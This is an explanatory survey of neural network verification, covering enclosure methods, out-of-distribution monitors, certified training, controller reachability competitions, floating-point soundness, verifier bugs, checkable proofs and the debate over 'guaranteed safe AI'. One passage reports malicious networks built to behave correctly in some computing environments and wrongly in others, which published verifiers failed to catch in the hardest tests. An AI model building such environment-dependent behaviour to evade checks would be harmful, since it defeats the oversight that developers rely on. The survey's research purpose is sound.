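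Such a list is useful to someone who prefers run-time checks, because it shows where the network needs a backup. But proving the rule in advance requires the verifier to analyse the network, which the run-time check was meant to avoid. The largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 ReLUs, whereas a check on single commands would work equally well on a much larger one.

In another test, a network steered an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because rare gusts could make it fail. A run-time check would have replaced the unsafe commands without anyone having to find those regions first, if a safe alternative existed.

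### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

All of these checks need a formula for safe outputs, and nobody has one for a network that recognises traffic signs. A program that could tell whether the label "stop sign" was right would make the network unnecessary. Researchers have therefore built monitors that test whether the network is processing an input in a familiar way.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) describe a program that records the values of neurons in layers near the output while the network classifies its training examples. For each class, the program groups similar values and draws the smallest box around each group. At run time, it warns the user if the neurons' values lie outside every box for the class the network has chosen.

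In a small example with two neurons, the training inputs of one class produce values from 0.3 to 0.52 in the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. A new input that produces 0.2 and 0.4 lies outside the box formed by these ranges, so the monitor warns that it may be something new. An input that produces 0.31 and 0.5 lies inside, so the monitor accepts it, although no training input combined such a low first value with such a high second one.

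These boxes overapproximate the values seen in training, but they may not contain all the values that ordinary new inputs will produce. A warning therefore suggests that an input is unfamiliar, but doesn't prove that the output is wrong. If the monitor used a box drawn around the speeds and distances in the braking car's training data, it could raise an alarm when the car was moving very slowly towards an unusually distant obstacle, even though every command was safe. It would raise no alarm in a familiar situation, such as travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 45 metres away, even when the network commanded 1.5.

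Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and then showing them images from all the classes. A correct warning was one about an image that the network had misclassified, usually because its class was new. Their results favour simple boxes:

- On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers caught more of these images and raised fewer false alarms than a tighter shape, the octagon, on a single layer. They took 2 seconds to run, compared with 121 for the octagons.
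- With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. Larger boxes also let more unfamiliar images through, so 9% was the setting that caught the most without any false alarms.
- When the boxes also covered the known classes in the test data, the false alarms disappeared and detection barely changed on most tasks. This suggests that false alarms come mainly from having too few examples, but it isn't a fair measure of performance on new data.
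- On traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were too small to work well until the researchers used larger groups and enlarged each box by 10%.

Monitoring took less than a millisecond per image. An earlier monitor that stored on-off patterns of neurons ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

A common alternative is to warn the user whenever the network's confidence is low. Henzinger and colleagues found that this worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because it often assigned very high confidence to images from other classes. Even a threshold of 99% missed many of these images.

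A box becomes much more useful if someone proves what the network does with every value inside it. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* attempts such a proof for an Audi network that takes camera images and suggests where a car should drive next. Such a network is too large to verify starting from the input pixels, and nobody can define "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels. The method therefore encloses the values that a late layer produced on training images from a stretch of German motorway, and verifies only the layers after it. A second, small network takes the same late layer's values as input and classifies whether the road bends right.

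With this method, the verifier proved that the main network never suggests steering far to the left when the second network reports a right-hand bend, but it couldn't prove that the main network never suggests driving straight on. Plain boxes were often too loose, so the researchers also recorded the range of differences between neighbouring neurons.

The proof covers any image, even an unfamiliar one, as long as the late layer's values stay within the recorded limits. A monitor checks this at run time. But if the second network fails to recognise a right-hand bend, the main network may output a command to steer far to the left while every value stays within its limits, and the monitor will give no warning.

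## How much certainty is lost to loose enclosures

If better methods could make every enclosure tight, engineers would rely less on statistical estimates and backup controllers. Where some looseness is unavoidable, they have to split the problem, retrain the network or accept undecided cases. Looseness is much less serious in a single pass through a network than in a controller whose outputs affect its next inputs.

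### The barrier for one neuron at a time

The output of the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best upper bound from zonotopes, approximate stars and backward linear bounds was 0.75. These methods relate each neuron's output only to its own input, and the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains all the possible input-output pairs. No choice of slopes or weights can therefore bring the bound below 0.75, so none of these methods can prove the limit of 0.6 without splitting.

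*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that two kinds of verifier have the same best bound. One replaces each ReLU with a triangle. The other keeps the true ReLU and attaches an adjustable weight to each constraint, and for that reason had seemed likely to do better. The theorem assumes a convex input set and also covers sigmoids and several other activation functions. It doesn't apply to methods that split the problem or bound several neurons jointly.

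To find out how much this barrier matters in practice, they computed the best bounds that triangles allow by solving linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a large cluster. The table shows some results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some allowed change to the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1.

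| How the network was trained | Allowed change | Error on unchanged images | True share | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.2–13.5% | at most 26.4% | at most 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.3–34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

(The true share is a range where the exact solver ran out of time on some images.)

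For the first network, perfecting the triangles lowered the bound by about 9 percentage points, but it was still at least 13 points too high. This is strong evidence against relying on better single-neuron bounds alone to remove looseness. The last row is much more encouraging. Even the fast bound was less than 4 points too high for that network, because its designers had trained it with such bounds in mind.

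Salman and colleagues also measured how much they could change an image before the proof failed, and compared this with the smallest change that a gradient attack needed to fool the network. On digit classifiers trained in the first two ways, the attack needed a change 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proof could cover. They tested only ten images, and the attack may have missed smaller changes that would have worked, so looseness may not explain the whole gap.

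### Bounding neurons jointly

In the example, the two neurons output p and q. For every input, p − q is at most 0.5. The triangles don't include this inequality because it involves both neurons. Adding it proves that f is at most 0.5, since f = (p − q) − q and q is never negative. A second inequality involving both neurons, q ≤ p/2, proves that f is at least 0. Together, the two inequalities make the enclosure exact without any splitting.

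Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons in a large network takes too much computation. Shmuel and Katz therefore use them only for a few neurons, which they choose with rules designed for branch and bound. On fully connected digit classifiers, their method helped the verifier Marabou solve 49% more questions and reduced its running time by 17%. They compared it only with other methods inside Marabou, so the result doesn't show whether joint bounds would help the leading tools as much.

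A verifier can also get past the barrier by using tighter constraints on single neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this, and reports that its fast algorithm proves more than any method restricted to triangles could. The extra precision can come from using the inputs individually as well as their sum. Suppose y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle uses only the sum, so at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 it allows y to be as high as 1. But x₁ is at most 1, so y can never exceed 1 + x₂, which at this point is 0, the correct value.

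Joint bounds also have a limit, which Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) call a "universal convex barrier" in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. A small example shows how convexity loses precision. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and let the next layer compute the smaller of the two as a − ReLU(a − b). At least one of a and b is always 0, so the output is always 0. The smallest convex region containing every reachable pair (a, b) is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It includes (0.5, 0.5), where the output would be 0.5. A verifier that passes only this region to the next layer can't prove that the output is at most 0.4, even though its joint bounds on the first layer are as tight as convexity allows.

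Cutting X at x = 0 solves the problem, because the reachable pairs on each side form a straight line. Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations can always reach a complete answer if the verifier divides X into suitable convex pieces. Adding a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLU neurons to the network also works. Unless P = NP, both remedies must be slow in some cases, perhaps because the joint bounds are hard to compute. These results favour refinement. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, but some networks will still need splitting.

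### What intervals can never prove

Interval arithmetic is looser than any of these methods, and for some simple tasks no network makes it fully precise. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a network whose output must be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the strictest possible requirement is that each label hold everywhere within a distance of 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement, but interval arithmetic can't prove it in full for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

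The proof starts from the points −1 and 1, where the label changes and a continuous network must output exactly 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network gives the same output at two inputs, some interval strictly between them has an interval enclosure that contains that output. Some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has an enclosure that contains 0, so the verifier can't prove that the output is positive on that interval.

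Take the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. On the inputs from −r to r, interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs reach r at once, and the lower bound is 1 − 2r. It therefore proves the middle label only up to a distance of 0.5, although the label is correct up to 1. A different network does much better:

f(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

Both ReLUs stay at zero until x is 0.9 away from the middle, so interval bounds are exact up to that distance. They prove the label up to a distance of 0.95. Moving the bends to 0.99 and making the slopes steeper extends this to 0.995. The theorem only rules out proving the label over the full distance of 1.

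This makes the three-point theorem less damaging than it sounds. Mirman and colleagues conclude that intervals lose precision that no choice of network can restore, and they offer this loss as an explanation for the poor results of certified training. But an engineer would rarely need the last half percent of the distance, and earlier work had already shown that suitable networks can closely approximate any continuous function while keeping interval bounds tight.

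The paper's other theorem is stronger but applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval analysis can't prove that all of them keep their labels within a distance α, however wide the layer is. For a distance of 0.5, that is nine points. Deeper networks can avoid this limit.

Tighter relaxations do better on functions of one input. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network on which triangle or DeepPoly bounds are exact. With bounds that treat several neurons jointly, this holds for every continuous piecewise linear function of one input. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the choice of bounds.

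### Training a network to suit the bounds

In certified training, developers put the bounds into the quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Certified training instead does the following for each example:

1. Draw a box around the input that contains every allowed change.
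2. Pass the box through the network with interval arithmetic.
3. Take the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of these worst-case scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

*BernBRS* (2026) uses this loss for image classifiers. Suppose the right class scores between 1 and 3 and the only other class scores between 0 and 2. At the centre of the box the scores are 2 and 1, and the ordinary loss is 0.31. The worst-case scores are 1 and 2, which give a loss of 1.31, so minimising this loss strongly favours separating the two intervals.

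The pressure can be misplaced, because the score intervals can overlap even when the correct class always scores highest. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes methods that avoid this by bounding the difference between the scores, but similar looseness can still arise in earlier layers.

Bounds on an untrained network can be very loose, so developers often begin training with small boxes. *BernBRS* starts at a tenth of the intended size. After each pass through the training data, it enlarges the boxes by a quarter if the bounds certify at least 80% of 2,000 test images, and shrinks them by a fifth otherwise. Using test images for this adjustment, and again to choose which version of the network to keep, probably makes the reported accuracy higher than it would be on new data.

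Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy. The digit classifier trained for verification in the table above got 95.9% of unchanged images right, and the best triangle bounds certified 82.8%. The network with ordinary training got 98% of unchanged images right, but the same bounds certified only 73.6% of images against a change one-fifth as large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy in 2021 at 60.5% and the best ordinary accuracy above 95%. The networks behind the 95% figure were trained for ordinary accuracy alone, so the gap combines the accuracy lost by making a network robust with the accuracy lost by making that robustness provable.

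Salman and colleagues expected tighter bounds to give better results "in all cases", but certified training has been an exception. They mention a 2018 study in which carefully tuned training with loose interval bounds gave the best verified accuracy of the time, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places interval bounds at the core of all recent leading methods.

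One likely reason is that training adjusts the weights in small steps, which works badly if the loss jumps. A common rule for backward linear bounds is to use whichever lower line leaves less area. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to u, the rule gives slope 0 when u is slightly below 1, so the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. When u passes 1, the rule gives slope 1, and the bound suddenly drops to −1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

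A network trained with bounds in its loss also adapts to those bounds. Interval training discourages subtraction of large, related values, because intervals bound the result loosely. Intervals are therefore much tighter on a network trained this way than on an ordinary one, so their looseness on ordinary networks is a poor guide to how well interval training works.

For developers who can choose how to train a network, these results are the best theoretical and practical support for enclosures that take little compute. *Position* (2025) lists an extra training loss as a requirement of bound-based certification. That requirement is too strict, since α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu question without retraining the networks, but it identifies a weakness. Engineers who receive a finished network can't change how it was trained, and those who can may not want to lose accuracy by doing so.

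### When outputs become inputs

A controller's output changes the state of the machine, and the new state is the controller's next input. A verifier encloses the states the machine can reach after one step, then starts the next step from that enclosure. If the enclosure includes states the machine can't reach, the verifier treats them as real from then on.

Suppose the system rotates its state by 45° around the origin at every step, and the verifier encloses the result in an upright box. An upright square of width 1 then needs a box of width √2. The next step rotates the whole box, so the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set, which is still a square of width 1.

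Drawing boxes more often makes this worse. If the system makes the same movement in steps of 15°, with a new box after each step, the final box is about 438 times as wide as it needs to be, instead of 32 times. Each new box widens the result by a smaller factor, but there are three times as many boxes.

In this case, a zonotope solves the problem entirely, because it can represent a tilted square exactly and a rotation is linear, so it adds no error. Boxes also do better when the system pulls its states together. If every step halved the state as well as rotating it, the box would shrink by about 30% per step. A neural controller is harder to enclose tightly because its unstable neurons can add new error at every step, even with zonotopes.

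### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

The ARCH-COMP competition tests verifiers on systems of this kind. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 tasks. The results for immrax aren't directly comparable with the rest, because it modeled the controller as responding continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The other three tools settled every version they tried of seven tasks, including cruise control and a vertical collision-avoidance system. They had more difficulty with the other five tasks.

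| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | proved for fewer starting states, 227 s | unknown | no result |
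| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

The navigation task gives the clearest evidence that training can reduce looseness. It has two controllers, one trained in the ordinary way on single states and the other on sets of states. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 640 parts for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the other. The comparison covers only two networks, but the set-trained one was easier for all three tools to analyze.

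Splitting also made the quadrotor proof possible for CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach was not precise enough for the full task and succeeded only when every starting range was cut to a hundredth of its width. With six uncertain starting values, the reduced set has one part in 10¹² of the original volume.

On the pole-balancing task, CORA's proof covers starting ranges 40% as wide as intended in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the intended starting states. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent steps make the enclosures looser, as they do for the rotating square.

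No tool solved the docking task, which limits the spacecraft's speed to a value that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear condition for the failures, but CORA's developers also report that the reachable set "explodes" over time, although simulations look stable. In the worst starting state, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an error of 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach completed the proof with the range of starting velocities halved, which lowers the highest starting speed to about 0.2 metres per second.

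The controllers in these tasks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than many networks in the competition for single passes. The set of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster. Looseness is therefore a serious practical limit for feedback systems, though no theorem shows that it is permanent. The results favour refinement when few starting values are uncertain. For longer or more complex tasks, they strengthen the case for run-time checks, which don't accumulate looseness because they start from the measured state at each step.

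One can also prove a system safe without following it through time. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network B that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state. Wherever B is zero, the system's motion must make B decrease. A system that begins in a starting state can then never reach an unsafe one.

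The loss is computed from enclosures of B and of its rate of change. If it reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere they need to, and the finished network is the proof. Loose enclosures can still keep the loss above zero for a valid B, but the looseness doesn't build up from one time step to the next.

### Working from both ends

Another way to limit the build-up is to follow the system forwards from its starting states and backwards from the states it must avoid. In the rotating example, suppose the unsafe set is also a square of width 1. Following the system forwards for all ten steps produces a box 32 wide, so the proof succeeds only if the centre of that box is at least 16.5 from the centre of the unsafe square along one axis. With five steps forwards and five backwards, each box is only about 5.7 wide, and their centres need to be only about 5.7 apart along one axis.

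*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis for systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. FABRIC overapproximates the set of states that might enter the unsafe region and underapproximates the set of states certain to reach the goal. The backward proof succeeds if the first set contains no starting states and the second contains all of them.

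The backward condition for the goal is also stricter than the forward one. It requires all starting states to be in the goal at the same time, whereas the forward condition lets each state arrive at its own time. If some states reach the goal after three steps and leave before the others arrive after five, the forward condition holds but the backward one fails.

Backward analysis is difficult because the verifier must find the states that lead to a given set through both the network and the machine's nonlinear motion. FABRIC encloses the nonlinear functions between flat-sided shapes and gives three ways to underapproximate those states, which trade precision against speed. Akinwande and colleagues report that their backward methods significantly outperform earlier ones, and that combining them with forward analysis improves verification of neural feedback systems.

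## Whether the certificate holds for the deployed system

An enclosure, however tight, proves something only about a mathematical function f, an input set X and a safe set S. The deployed system runs a program that only approximates f, may receive inputs outside X, and has to be safe in practice, which S may not fully capture. Any of these differences can prevent a correct proof from applying to the system.

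### Rounding

Proofs usually treat weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in 32-bit format and 16 in 64-bit format. They round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

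Verifiers also round, and if one rounds an upper bound down, its enclosure may miss some of the outputs. Outward rounding prevents this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With two decimal places, for example, one third becomes the interval [0.33, 0.34]. In the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers say that the tool maintains "floating-point soundness", which outward rounding is meant to achieve.

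In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this solves only half of the problem. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact value of f, and practically sound if they contain every value the deployed program can output. They prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is always theoretically sound. It is also practically sound if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the deployed program. But if the order can vary, the bounds for some sums miss a possible result, even when every number in the sum is fixed. Zonotopes and backward linear bounds can fail in the same way. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed program would still round.

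They also tested eight published verifiers, in ten configurations, on malicious networks designed to work normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. Most of these networks classified either 98% or 0.1% of handwritten digits correctly, depending on the environment. Every configuration detected the problem in the easiest test, but none detected it in the hardest test or when it depended on the numerical precision of the deployed program. They did not test PyRAT.

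These results matter most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust, because a certificate can't rule out this kind of tampering. They are weaker evidence about untampered networks. The upper end of the enclosure [−0.5, 0.75] is 0.05 below the limit of 0.8, and errors in the seventh digit can't add up to 0.05 in a network with two neurons. Large networks add up many more numbers, so their engineers would need to work out how big the error can get.

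Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that any such tool will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. An engineer could force the program to add numbers in a fixed order and have the verifier use the same order, or could use fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. Integers are easier still, since adding them gives the same result in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow. That is an advantage of 8-bit networks like those in the Airbus project. Run-time checks avoid the problem by testing the output the program actually produced.

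### Wrong verdicts on record

Verifiers can also have ordinary software bugs. The table shows how many wrong results the competition organisers recorded in the main track. In 2025 they counted twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, then also accepting those that missed by up to a millionth.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
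| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 14 |
| ACT | not entered | not entered | 10 |
| Agate | not entered | not entered | 955 |

These numbers are too high as a measure of how often the tools certified false claims, because they also include cases where a tool reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample. Agate received no credit for any refutation in 2026, so most of its 955 errors were probably of this kind.

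The extra errors in the second column were all claimed proofs, because accepting more counterexamples meant that more of them contradicted a proof. But an input that misses the unsafe set by less than a millionth doesn't refute the original property, so PyRAT may have been right both times. Kaulen and colleagues tried the tolerance because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the question, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be correct. The 2026 rules avoid this problem, but borderline cases can still be judged either way because the organisers' own run of the network also uses floating-point numbers.

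In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of hiding known counterexamples from gradient searches, which the 2026 competition also used. Their 26 small networks contain 206 such counterexamples, so any proof of safety for one of these cases must be wrong.

α,β-CROWN gave 10 false proofs when it split neurons and 7 when it split inputs. NeuralSAT gave 10 and 4, and the 2023 version of a verifier called Marabou gave 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could handle the 20 questions about vision transformers.

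α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason, which was a bug in a library that both use to compute bounds. Some image networks have average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across the image and average the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without any warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with a commercial optimiser. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had also reported proofs for an entire set of vision transformer questions, and these turned out to be unsound.

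The shared bug shows that two tools can return the same wrong verdict because they share code. All the false proofs involved average pooling, an S-shaped activation function or a vision transformer, rather than plainer ReLU networks. This suggests that engineers should be most careful with layers that verifiers have only recently begun to support.

### Proofs that another program can check

Claims of safety are harder to check than counterexamples, so a few verifiers now produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. The user then has to trust the checker but not the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a method for producing such proofs in Marabou.

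The proof records how the verifier split the problem and why each part is safe. Take the two-neuron network, f(x) = p − 2q, with p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5). A proof that its output never reaches 0.6 needs one split:

- If the first neuron is off, p = 0. Since q ≥ 0, the output is at most 0.
- If the first neuron is on, p = x. Adding q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2q ≥ x − 0.5, so the output is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

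For each part, the proof lists how many times to count each inequality. In the first part the checker counts q ≥ 0 twice, and in the second it counts each of the two inequalities once. It adds them up, confirms that the total contradicts an output of 0.6, and checks that the two parts cover every case. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the numbers. By the Farkas lemma, suitable numbers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

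Proofs about real networks are much longer. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured them in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* and developed ways to remove intermediate results that the verifier derived but the proof didn't need. The table compares the original method with one of the shortening methods. Size is the average number of weight lists per proof.

| Test set | Size, original | Size, shortened | Verification time | Checking time |
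|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 s → 295 s | 66 s → 8 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 s → 93 s | 14 s → 3 s |
| CORA (digits) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 s → 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 14.7 s → 14.9 s | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |

On the CORA networks, checking a proof from the original method took longer than the average verification run. Memory was a bigger obstacle, and the original method ran out of its 16 gigabytes on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu questions. The simplest of the new methods never ran out of memory and raised the number of proofs from 82 to 107, but it timed out on 29 questions after five hours each. α,β-CROWN took less than two minutes on each ACAS Xu question in the competition, but it ran on a graphics processor and didn't have to produce checkable proofs.

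Better engineering will probably shorten proofs further, but there may be a limit. A counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe. If every safe network also had a short proof of safety, two classes of problems called NP and coNP would be the same. Whether NP equals coNP is a major open question.

The checker can have faults too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written and proved correct in Imandra, a programming language that supports such proofs. The proof includes the Farkas lemma. A checker may also reject a flawed proof of a true property, but this is much safer than accepting a proof of a false one, because the user receives a warning.

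Checkable proofs are the best remedy for bugs in verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them is a long-term goal for the competition. But these proofs still describe the exact function f, not the rounded version that runs on the machine, so they don't solve the problem that Szász and colleagues identified.

### The chosen inputs and the chosen specification

A proof about X gives no information about other inputs, although monitors can sometimes detect that an input is outside X. In many published proofs, X is very small. In MetaRoom, a competition test set for recognising indoor objects, the camera typically moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a four-thousandth of a degree. Proofs for such small movements may be a good test of a verifier, but they are of little use for a robot driving down a corridor.

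Image classifiers have a similar problem. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into categories and was trained with recent methods to be easy to certify. It classifies 42% of the photographs correctly, but only 28% provably so when each pixel may change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

Other test sets use a much larger X. One covers every state within fixed bounds for nine control tasks, but each network includes a model of the system's motion, and the proof depends on that model being right. In another test set, one network generates distorted digits and a second network classifies them. A proof covers every distortion the first network can generate in the chosen range, but real distortions may look different.

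The specification can also leave out something important. For the competition's object-detection network, the property holds if at least one of the boxes it draws still identifies the right object after the image has changed. A network could satisfy this property while also detecting a pedestrian who isn't there. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, S would then contain unsafe outputs. This is the enlarged safe set S⁺ from earlier. A tighter enclosure or a checkable proof can't correct it, so someone has to notice what is missing and rewrite S.

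### What verifiers have proved about language models

The safeNLP test set comes closest to a standard benchmark for language, but its networks each have only 128 hidden neurons and about 4,200 parameters. One recognises when a person is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other is meant to help prevent medical chatbots from giving harmful advice.

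A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which defines a point. The designers took a sentence that the network should recognise, generated variations with typos, changed words or different phrasing, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in that box correctly.

The proof covers all the variations that the designers generated, but a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box. α,β-CROWN refuted most of the properties, but some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT or the chatbot, and the chatbot could still give a false answer after the question is recognised.

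Two papers from 2026 analyse transformers directly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* studies attention heads, the parts of a transformer that score how relevant the words in a text are to one another. Attention heads compute these scores using the kind of products that make transformers hard to enclose, and the paper uses a type of zonotope that can represent those products exactly in some transformers. To prove that one word always gets the highest score, the paper bounds the differences between scores, as PyRAT does for classes.

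The experiments include BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million parameters, and use sets of five paraphrases. Simple boxes around the inputs were too loose to distinguish two attention heads, but more detailed sets did distinguish them. The methods are designed for models up to the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. These certificates describe how part of a model works internally and fall far short of proving what the model will write.

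*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, but it changes the model before verifying it. It replaces one mechanism for handling quotation marks with a short program, then adjusts the model so that it can't bypass the program. The resulting circuit has three connections. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the paper proves that the circuit makes the same choices as the program, that it needs all three connections, and that small changes to its internal values don't alter its choices. The paper states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2". The proofs also cover only those 1,280 prompts, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

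*ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper cited by Ladner and colleagues, aims to verify large GPT models. But none of the proofs described here shows that a chatbot will give a harmless answer to every prompt. Such a proof would need an X that contains all the prompts people might type and an S that contains only harmless text, and nobody has written down an S like that.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

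Some researchers want to use formal proofs for much more capable AI systems. In 2024, the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed combining a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, with a safety specification and a verifier. The AI system can act only if the verifier shows that the predicted effects satisfy the specification. This is similar to the run-time check on the braking car. Nobody has to verify the internals of a huge language model, but the world model and the specification become the difficult parts to get right.

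Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself" and would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose developers could guarantee that its software would run as designed but not that the lander would reach the ground safely.

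*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the proposal, quotes these objections and accepts that the guarantees are about a model. It answers that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is a "sound overapproximation" of how the world behaves. For instance, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45, and it is enough to prove some useful properties.

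The logic is sound, and the same reasoning allows a verifier to use R⁺ in place of R. But it is much harder to show that an overapproximation of a road or a crowd contains everything it should. A verifier has the formula for every layer of a network, so it can prove that its enclosure misses nothing, but nobody has such a formula for a road or a crowd. The model of the braking car assumes that the brakes achieve at least 5.8 metres per second squared. This covers every better brake, but on ice the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

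The post proposes run-time monitors as a second line of defence. If observations differ from the model's predictions, the system switches to a backup. This helps if the difference appears before the damage is done. The post also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, which shows that a simplified model can be useful. But the post acknowledges that the simulation has no certified error bound, so the example doesn't show that the model is sound.

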